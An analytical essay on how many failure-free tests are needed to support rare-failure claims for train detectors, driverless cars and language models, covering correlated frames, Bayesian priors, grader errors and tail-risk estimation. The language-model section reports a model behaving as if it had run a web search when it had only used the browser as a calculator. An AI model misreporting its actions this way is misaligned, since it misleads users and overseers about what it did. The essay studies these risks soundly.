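None of the four guarantees gives the probability that a train will miss a stop signal. The first doesn't account for undetected signals, so it can't support any hazard rate. The second counts images, and an image with five signals passes even if the boxes cover only four. The third is closer to the required probability, but it averages over images and counts those with no signal as having zero loss. If half the images showed no signal, an average loss of 10% would allow an average loss of 20% in the rest.

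A hazard analysis needs the probability of a miss per stop signal passed. Suppose a train passes 20 signals an hour, one of which is at stop, and takes ten pictures of each. The following table shows what a 10% miss rate could mean.

| Reading of "10% missed" | Result per hour |
|---|---|
| One image in ten misses its signal | 20 bad images, most of them harmless |
| One stop signal in ten is missed in all ten images | 0.1 missed stop signals |
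| Each image misses independently, and one detection is enough | 10⁻¹⁰ missed stop signals |

The last two rows differ by a factor of a billion. The lower figure would meet even the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, while the higher one is ten million times that limit. Andéol and colleagues can't settle which is closer to the truth, because they kept detections at least five seconds apart to avoid repeating the same signals. This spacing was sensible for calibration, but it removed the information about how misses cluster during one approach.

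Finding the signal is also only part of the task, since the system must then recognise what it shows. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) simulates the consequences for a whole train and adds a check that accepts detections only where a map shows a signal. The check prevents needless stops, but the train can still overrun a stop signal that the system misses. Each configuration had 500 simulated runs, which even with no failures could not support a claimed failure rate below 0.6% per run at 95% confidence.

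If the train meets one stop signal an hour, the SIL 4 limit allows it to miss one in 100 million. With 1,914 calibration images, the smallest marginal miss probability that can be guaranteed is about 1 in 1,900, even if each image counts as a separate signal. Andéol and colleagues think it improbable that conformal prediction alone can reach low enough risk levels.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

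Redundancy can let weak detectors meet a strict target. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, design a redundant obstacle detection system for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They use a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, reasoning that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

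Gleirscher and colleagues' basic module has two channels, each with its own camera. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses one only if both channels miss it. From published results, they conclude that neither channel can currently get below a miss probability of 0.02, and they work through the case of 0.04. If the channels fail independently, the module then misses an obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.

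They assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded camera data twice in 24 hours. One module then has a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (They print 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match their own inputs.) This is over 1,000 times the THR, so they combine three modules and brake the train whenever the modules disagree. All three must now miss the same obstacle, which gives

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

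almost 300 times better than the THR. Even if each of the six channels missed one obstacle in ten, the same multiplication would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ and still meet it.

This result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. At two demands a day, the complete system can miss about one obstacle in 830,000 and still meet the THR. If all six channels missed the same one obstacle in 1,000, such as a dark object on an unlit track, the hazard rate would be at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 830 times the THR. More channels of the same kind wouldn't help with those obstacles.

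Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence between the two channels. For each image, they identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision and check whether the two sets are related. However, two channels can rely on different pixels and still both fail when an obstacle is hard to see. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument about separately written programs. A test on a few thousand images also can't rule out a shared weakness that affects one obstacle in 100,000.

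They also want to reduce the number of test images. They divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into groups, so that the network treats all images in a group alike, and draw random images until every group has appeared. They then calculate how many more draws it would take to reveal a further group that the network misses. They don't say how many tests this requires, leaving that to later work. But however the images are grouped, it takes about 3/p random draws to be 95% confident of revealing a group that has probability p, the same number as in the zero-failure rule.

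| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Obstacles without a miss |
|---|---|
| One channel misses at most 4% | 74 |
| One module misses at most 0.16% | 1,871 |
| The complete system meets the THR | 2.5 million |
| The complete system is as good as calculated | 730 million |

The first two rows are easy to demonstrate, although a channel that really misses 4% would usually fail a zero-failure test, so its developer would need a longer test that allows some misses. The third row is more demanding than the second because it doesn't assume independence.

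A follow-up paper, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), adds an upper confidence limit for the network's remaining error probability. It again concludes that the combined system can meet SIL 3, and proposes certifying it by using ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, and ISO 21448 alongside the railway standards. The extra standards matter because EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, as Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge. A new edition of EN 50129 passed its approval stage in March 2026, according to CENELEC's catalogue entry (*EN 50129*, 2026), but the contents list of the 2024 draft has no section on machine learning.

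### A hypothetical target of 10⁻⁸ per hour

Suppose a driverless train meets one obstacle per 1,000 hours, and the THR for missing it is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The allowed miss probability is

10⁻⁸ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per obstacle.

The developer needs about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss to support this figure with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule. An encounter means one complete approach to one obstacle, however many images the camera takes. In normal service, 300,000 encounters would take 300 million hours. Twenty test sites, each staging one encounter every ten minutes around the clock, could finish in about three and a half months. The staged encounters would have to match the real mix of people, vehicles, fallen trees and weather.

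The calculation treats the demand rate as known, but engineers must estimate it from records. If a railway logs ten obstacles in 10,000 hours, the estimate is one per 1,000 hours, but the true rate could easily be higher. To keep 95% confidence in the final claim, the developer can split the 5% doubt equally between the upper bounds on the demand rate and the probability of a miss, requiring 97.5% confidence in each.

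| Obstacle record | Upper limit on demands per 1,000 hours | Allowed miss probability | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known exactly | 1.00 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 1,000 in 1,000,000 hours | 1.06 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 392,000 |
| 100 in 100,000 hours | 1.22 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 449,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 hours | 1.84 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 678,000 |

A short operating record more than doubles the number of test encounters needed. Collecting more operating data is probably cheaper than staging another 200,000 encounters, since ordinary trains with drivers can supply it.

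The table assumes that obstacles arrive at a constant rate, which they don't. For example, half of all obstacles might appear during storms, which take up 1% of operating hours, and the detector might miss one obstacle in 10,000 during storms and one in a million otherwise. The miss probability would then be 2 × 10⁻⁶ averaged over hours, which seems to meet the target, but 5 × 10⁻⁵ averaged over obstacles, which is five times too high. The formula needs the average over obstacles, so storms need to account for as large a share of obstacle encounters in the test as they will in service.

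The rate also depends on what counts as an obstacle. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), national authorities may set different minimum sizes and detection criteria. A railway that includes smaller objects will record more demands, and the allowed miss probability will fall in proportion. The developer must use the same definition in the record and the test. Otherwise, the developer could multiply a demand rate based only on cars by a miss probability that covers cars and people.

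Comparing the system with a human driver would avoid the need to estimate the demand rate, because both would face the same obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) notes that railway standards already use a human error probability, which is the error rate per task. If drivers missed one obstacle in 1,000, a system would need 2,995 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as good. The human error rate is hard to establish because incidents are rare and operators are reluctant to publish them, so some of the available figures come from theoretical analysis instead of observation. The comparison must also specify the distance at which a detection counts, since a detection too late for a freight train to stop is a miss for safety purposes.

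## ASILs, driving distance and correlated frames in automated driving

Railway engineers start from a tolerable rate for each hazard, but carmakers have no such rate for missed pedestrians. The hourly limits in ISO 26262 cover only random hardware faults, and a detector can miss someone in dark clothes at night even when its hardware is working. The ASIL therefore sets no limit on how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

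### Acceptance criteria in ISO 21448

For hazards of this kind, ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle. Patel and Jung (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that an acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and that a validation target is a value developers use to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. Developers can also derive performance targets for single components, such as a limit on how often a sensor reports an object that isn't there.

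For example, a carmaker might accept at most one injury from needless emergency braking per ten million hours of driving. If one needless stop in 100 causes an injury, the car can make at most one every 100,000 hours. The validation target could then be 300,000 hours of driving without a needless stop, which gives 95% confidence by the zero-failure rule. All the inputs come from the carmaker's own risk analysis, so another carmaker could defend different ones.

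The standard also requires developers to evaluate triggering conditions, such as heavy rain, which set off a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. But Patel and Jung point out that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment, so they tested whether a target met in one condition is still met in another.

### A LiDAR detector at long range and in rain

Patel and Jung's October 2026 study uses LiDAR, a sensor that scans its surroundings with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points for each frame. They trained groups of four neural networks to find cars in these clouds. They measured uncertainty in two ways, by how much the four networks' estimates of a car's position and size differed and by how uncertain the networks' predictions were that the car existed. The software rejected any detection whose uncertainty was above a threshold.

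The performance target limited the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung fixed three limits in advance (10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴) and two looser ones (5% and 10%) for exploration. They chose each threshold with Learn then Test, a method related to conformal calibration. It guarantees with 95% confidence that the limit holds, but only for data like those used to choose the threshold.

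They then applied the same threshold in a different condition, switching between near and far cars, clear weather and rain, or two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. Each test could show that the limit held, that it didn't, or that there was too little data to tell.

When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent trial, 168 of the 240 tests gave a definite answer. Thresholds set under other conditions often exceeded the 10% limit when applied to far cars or to rain. In one rain test, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%, but a standard score for how well the uncertainty measure separates right from wrong detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. A developer watching only that score would have missed the problem. The rain scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

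Some thresholds met the 10⁻² limit after the move, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. The system reported few nonexistent cars because it rejected most detections, including correct ones. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

Frames from one recording show the same cars on the same road, so Patel and Jung also counted each sequence as a single trial. Only five of the 240 tests then gave a definite answer, all at the 10% limit. Under the zero-failure rule, a 10⁻² limit requires at least 299 sequences to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it at the stricter confidence level they used. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, 24 of them in daytime rain, and KITTI's has 45. The results for rain and distance therefore suggest a problem but do not prove one.

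These minimums apply to each condition separately. A developer with 20 triggering conditions would need more than 13,000 sequences to support a limit of 10⁻², which is still a high error rate for a safety function.

### Miles without a fatality

Developers can also base an acceptance criterion on human drivers. In the United States, 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

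In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to match this rate. With ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and δ = 0.05, the zero-failure rule gives

n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't demonstrate safety before release.

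The largest published total is now close to their first figure. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million about a week into July.

This doesn't show that Waymo's cars match the human fatality rate, because the calculation requires that no deaths occurred over those miles. Waymo's safety page counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, without giving a separate number of deaths. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

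The comparison also has to use similar roads and vehicles. The national death rate includes motorcycles, country roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures come from five urban areas. If human drivers cause fewer deaths per mile on those streets than they do nationally, Waymo would need more miles to show that it matches them.

Measuring the rate of common events takes far less driving. An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is therefore strong. They probably also cause fewer deaths, but a 68% reduction in all crashes doesn't imply a 68% reduction in fatal ones.

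A per-mile average can also hide one dangerous condition. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led Californian regulators to intervene. The human crash rates on Waymo's safety page exclude freeways, so its comparison couldn't have revealed this problem. If construction zones made up 0.1% of Waymo's miles, those 271,000 miles would support an upper bound of only about one death per 90,000 miles, even if nobody had died in them.

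### Using evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything an assessor knows about the car before it goes on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include this knowledge by using conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case approach that Bishop and colleagues had applied to reactor protection. Instead of a full prior distribution, which few assessors could justify, they ask for only two statements:

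- The assessor has confidence θ that the car's fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal g.
- The rate can't be below some tiny value, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because even a car with perfect software could lose a tyre.

Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. If the test produces no deaths, that prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above ε, the rate the assessor wants to rule out. Cars just above ε are the hardest unsafe cars to detect. The number of miles needed for confidence 1 − δ is then approximately

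n = ln[(1 − θ)(1 − δ) / (θδ)] / (ε − g).

In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, so g is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The claim, made with 95% confidence, is only that the car is as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues give the results for priors of 10% and 90%, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Miles needed without a death |
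|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A strong prior cuts the requirement to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but a weak one raises it well above that figure. A prior of 10% means starting with a 90% chance that the car is slightly worse than a human driver, so it takes more miles of testing to outweigh it. The mileages aren't directly comparable, because Kalra and Paddock use frequentist confidence, while Zhao and colleagues use Bayesian confidence.

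Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could justify a high prior. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods, with support from simulations and the record of similar systems. Even so, to show with 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver, the assessor must already be 90% sure that it is 100 times safer. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence by only five percentage points. As in the reactor case, no amount of failure-free operation can take the claim below g, the starting figure.

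The method also becomes very demanding after a death. To support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one death, an assessor with a 90% prior needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under the uniform prior. This is because the worst-case prior now puts the 90% on an almost perfect car, with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵. Such a car would almost never cause a death, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe.

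### New software and new cities

These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers update their software and expand to new cities. IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues that this requirement is too strict because a small change rarely makes a system much worse.

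Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the miles driven by one version count as evidence for the next. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim with a 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the next version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has direct 90% confidence in the new version, only a belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

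How certain an assessor can be depends on the change. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. The new system should then fail only when the old one would have failed too. This argument is stronger for a reactor than for a car, because an unnecessary shutdown is safe but an unnecessary stop on a freeway may not be. Fixing a known fault justifies less certainty because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Retraining a network probably justifies even less.

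### Effective sample size

When developers test the camera and its software separately from the car, they usually count frames instead of miles. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, but misses in neighbouring frames aren't independent.

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give as much information as the correlated ones. If n frames come from scenes of m frames each, the usual formula is

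effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between misses in the same scene. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the detector always misses either every frame of a scene or none.

Suppose that each scene lasts ten seconds, so m is 100, and that ρ is 0.5. An hour of video is then equivalent to 36,000 / 50.5, or about 713, independent frames. If the detector makes no mistakes in that hour, a developer who ignores the correlation would claim a miss rate below 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. With 713 frames, the bound is about 4.2 × 10⁻³, or 50 times weaker. This bound is only approximate, because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no misses.

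A faster camera, at 100 frames a second, would record 360,000 frames in the hour but raise the effective sample size only from 713 to 719.

Developers can estimate ρ only from misses, so they cannot estimate it from a test that has none. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each scene as one trial, which gives 360 trials for the hour.

### A small doubt about independence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor believes, but isn't certain, that tests are independent. Their model has two parameters: p, the probability that the system fails any given test, and q, the probability that it fails a test if it failed the previous one. If the tests are independent, q equals p. If q is 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test.

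In that extreme case, a system with a failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ has about a 99.99% chance of passing, regardless of the number of tests.

Salako and Zhao considered three assessors whose initial confidence that p was at most 10⁻⁴ ranged from 60% to 83%. Each allowed a 5% chance that failures tend to cluster. As the system passed more tests, their worst-case confidence at first rose almost as fast as if they were certain the tests were independent. It then levelled off, peaked and fell towards zero. Allowing instead a 5% chance that failures tend to alternate with successes made no visible difference.

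A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this happens. An assessor considers only three possibilities:

- a 60% chance that the system is good (p = 10⁻⁵) and the tests are independent;
- a 35% chance that it is bad (p = 10⁻³) and the tests are independent;
- a 5% chance that it is bad (p = 10⁻³) and q is 1.

| Tests without a failure | Probability that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
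| 1,000 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

If the tests are independent, passing the first 10,000 without a failure nearly rules out a bad system. But even the good system should fail about ten times in a million independent tests. A perfect record over a million tests is therefore better explained by a bad system whose tests were all alike.

A very large number of successes might mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking software couldn't recognise a failure. For example, if a developer's millions of frames all came from dry, empty roads, the tests could have been too easy.

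The fall to zero is a worst case, because the method assigns the doubt about independence in the way that most damages the claim. Salako and Zhao report that early results look better if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults, though this is hard to justify for a neural network. The developer can also reduce the doubt by checking that the test included difficult scenes and that known errors would have shown up.

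### Runs of missed frames

Correlation also changes the conversion from frames to hours. In the braking example from *The missing link*, an interruption becomes hazardous only after five frames in a row. The hazard rate therefore depends on how often runs of five or more misses occur.

Salako and Zhao's model gives this rate. A new run begins in any frame with probability p(1 − q), and it lasts for at least five frames with probability q⁴. At 36,000 frames an hour, the number of hazardous runs per hour is

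36,000 × p(1 − q)q⁴.

The table assumes that the car always has another vehicle ahead and that the detector misses it in one frame out of 1,000.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss (q) | Average run of misses | Runs of five or more per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 frame | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 frames | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 0.35 |

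The miss rate per frame is the same in every row, but the hazard rate ranges from about one every 28 billion hours to almost three an hour. In the last row, runs of misses become rarer again, but each lasts ten seconds on average. A performance target for single frames therefore can't ensure a safe hourly rate unless the developer also measures how misses cluster, which requires continuous video.

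### Frames, objects or rides

Developers can treat each frame, each object or each trip as a trial. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. To compare the three choices, we can assume, for illustration only, that each ride lasted 15 minutes, that the car had to detect 50 objects per ride, and that it never missed one.

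| Trial | Number in the month | 95% bound per trial | 95% bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 13.8 billion | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Object | 76 million | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ride | 1.5 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

All three bounds give the same hourly rate, which is 7,800 times Levy and Perl's target of 10⁻⁹, even though the bound per frame looks stricter than that target. The bound per frame fails if misses cluster within a ride, whereas the bound per ride requires only that rides are independent of one another.

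The choice of trial matters more when the detector does make mistakes. Suppose a test contains 1,000 objects, each visible in 50 frames, and the detector misses 20 objects in all 50 frames and detects the rest in every frame. The miss rate is 2% whether we count frames or objects, but the 95% upper bound on it is 2.1% with frames as trials and 2.9% with objects. If the target were 2.5%, the detector would pass only if frames were counted. Objects are the right trials here, because the other 49 frames of each object add no information.

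Even rides may not be independent, since they share software, weather and roadworks. In the extreme case, all rides in one area on one day would succeed or fail together. Waymo's two Californian areas would then provide only 60 trials in September, and the 95% confidence bound on the chance of failure would be 5% per area per day. The real dependence is surely much weaker, but the incidents in construction zones suggest that it isn't zero.

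## From a rate per query to a rate per day in language models

Language models answer billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026), so failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test can still happen daily. By comparison, Waymo's cars completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a seriously harmful answer to at most a share ε of queries, and users send it a billion queries a day. The expected number of harmful answers per day is then at most ε times a billion. The table also shows how long a test must be to support each claim at 95% confidence under the zero-failure rule.

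| Claimed ε | Harmful answers per day | Queries without a failure | Equivalent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 3 million | 4 minutes |
| 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 30 million | 43 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 3 billion | 3 days |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 3 trillion | 8 years |

As with camera frames, the number of queries per day cancels out, so the developer needs three days of traffic to show that a model fails at most once a day.

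The hourly equivalent of the daily figure depends on whether hours are counted for the whole service or for each user. One harmful answer a day across the whole service is 0.04 per hour, about 4,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. But if the billion queries come from 100 million people who send ten each, the rate for each person is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is well within the SIL 4 limit. The per-user calculation is closer to normal practice, because the standards set limits for one function in one machine. However, aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour is reassuring partly because fleets are small. With 100 million users, the same limit per user would allow a failure every ten hours across the service.

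### Cheap queries and unreliable graders

Road tests take years, but a developer can run millions of queries in parallel. If it costs a tenth of a cent to generate and grade an answer, three billion answers cost $3 million, which a large AI company can afford. Finding the harmful answers is much harder, because people can't read all three billion.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automatic graders with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but its results imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Three general-purpose language models raised fewer false alarms but caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful answers.

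If a grader catches a share r of failures, a clean test must be 1/r times as long. For a claim of 10⁻⁹, the test would need 3.1 billion queries with the best of these graders and 51 billion with the worst. This assumes that graders miss failures at random. If a grader never recognises a certain kind of harmful answer, no number of queries will reveal it, just as wrong labels limited what ImageNet could show.

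False alarms are easier to deal with because people can check the flagged answers. If the grader flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, people would have 300,000 harmless answers to read.

Statistical correction can replace some of this checking when failures are common. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many automatic ones to estimate a failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit ε on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers flagged,

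f + (r − f)ε,

where f is the false alarm rate. With r at 97% and f at 0.1%, a true limit of 5% becomes 4.9%. But a true limit of 10⁻⁹ becomes 0.1% plus about one in a billion. To use it, the developer would have to know f to within one in a billion, which would take about 10¹⁵ human labels.

### Failures that appear only on repetition

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

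To avoid so many repetitions, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. Their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so the comparison can't confirm the accuracy of estimates far below 10⁻⁴, some of which are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

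The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how a request is worded. For one model, an ordinary rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. A rate measured on a fixed list of questions may therefore be very different from the rate in service.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses fewer samples by concentrating on the inputs that a model most often gets wrong. On variations of school maths problems, it estimated error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Uniform sampling would need about 100 million answers to match that precision at an error rate of 0.01%. But maths problems have a definite answer, which makes grading much easier.

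### Forecasts from a thousand test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict failures in deployment from a much smaller test. They estimate the probability that the model's answer to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour, then use the ten highest values to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

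Suppose that the top 1% of test queries each have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 4.5, then 3.4. Among a billion queries, the worst query would then have about an 8.5% chance of producing the behaviour. If each further tenfold increase shrank the exponent by 15% instead, the chance would be about 0.5%, and ten data points could hardly rule that out.

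Most of the experiments concerned requests for information about dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts and checked them against larger sets, which had up to 90,000 queries for the worst-query forecasts. They compared their method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries.

| Forecast | Typical error, ten highest values | Typical error, log-normal curve |
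|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any single query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one bad answer in all, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 320 times |

The method is clearly better than fitting a curve to all the data. It underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. But a SIL band is only a factor of ten wide, and the forecasts come without a confidence level, so developers can use them as an early warning of a problem but not to support a claim that ε is below a limit.

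In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this is much faster than sampling and grading whole answers. They assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model. The deployments they simulated were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. They think reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice the three they checked.

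Angell and colleagues found that their own estimates could predict the worst case among unseen queries. However, they used about 2,300 queries to predict the worst case among 5,400, which hardly tests extrapolation.

### Estimates at one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study much rarer events in a much simpler setting. They feed random strings of tokens (word fragments) into models with one, two or four layers and estimate the probability that a particular token will be the model's top choice for the next one. The true probabilities range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton found these by running 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) of each kind through each model. The estimation methods may use only 2¹⁶ (65,536).

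One family of methods, importance sampling, here means searching for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. The other, activation extrapolation, works without finding such inputs. Its main version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This assumes the two parts are independent and turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

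Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because a search can miss a dangerous input that exists. The scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

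Many unadjusted estimates were exactly zero. A false zero is the worst kind of error for a safety claim because it looks like proof that the failure can't happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids many of these zeros by splitting a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of 10⁻⁹. This method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do best because it tends to estimate too high.

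These results are far from a safety claim about a commercial chatbot. The models are tiny, the inputs are random strings, and the "failure" is a single token, which a developer could block. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a similar stepwise method to whole answers from larger models, including GPT-5.4, with as few as 200 evaluations. They look for extremely long or repetitive answers, using artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary. They warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often these failures occur in deployment.

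### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tested a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next answer, and counted the failures with an automatic grader. After release, they repeated the count on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

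Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better on most of the failures whose rates changed substantially.

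Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. It would have just under a 10% chance of appearing. At a billion conversations a day, such a failure would happen about 100 times daily.

Heavy traffic gives language model developers an advantage that aircraft and car makers lack. With a good enough grader, a developer could check a claim of 10⁻⁹ within days of release, although any harmful answers would already have reached users by then.

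### When a rate per query is the wrong unit

A rude remark and a fatal dose of medicine could each count as one failed query. Aviation avoids this by setting a separate rate for each severity class, and a developer could do the same. For the worst harms, however, the required rates soon become too low to test. If society would tolerate one catastrophe per century from a service with a billion queries a day, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Demonstrating that rate would take a test with no failures over 300 years' worth of traffic.

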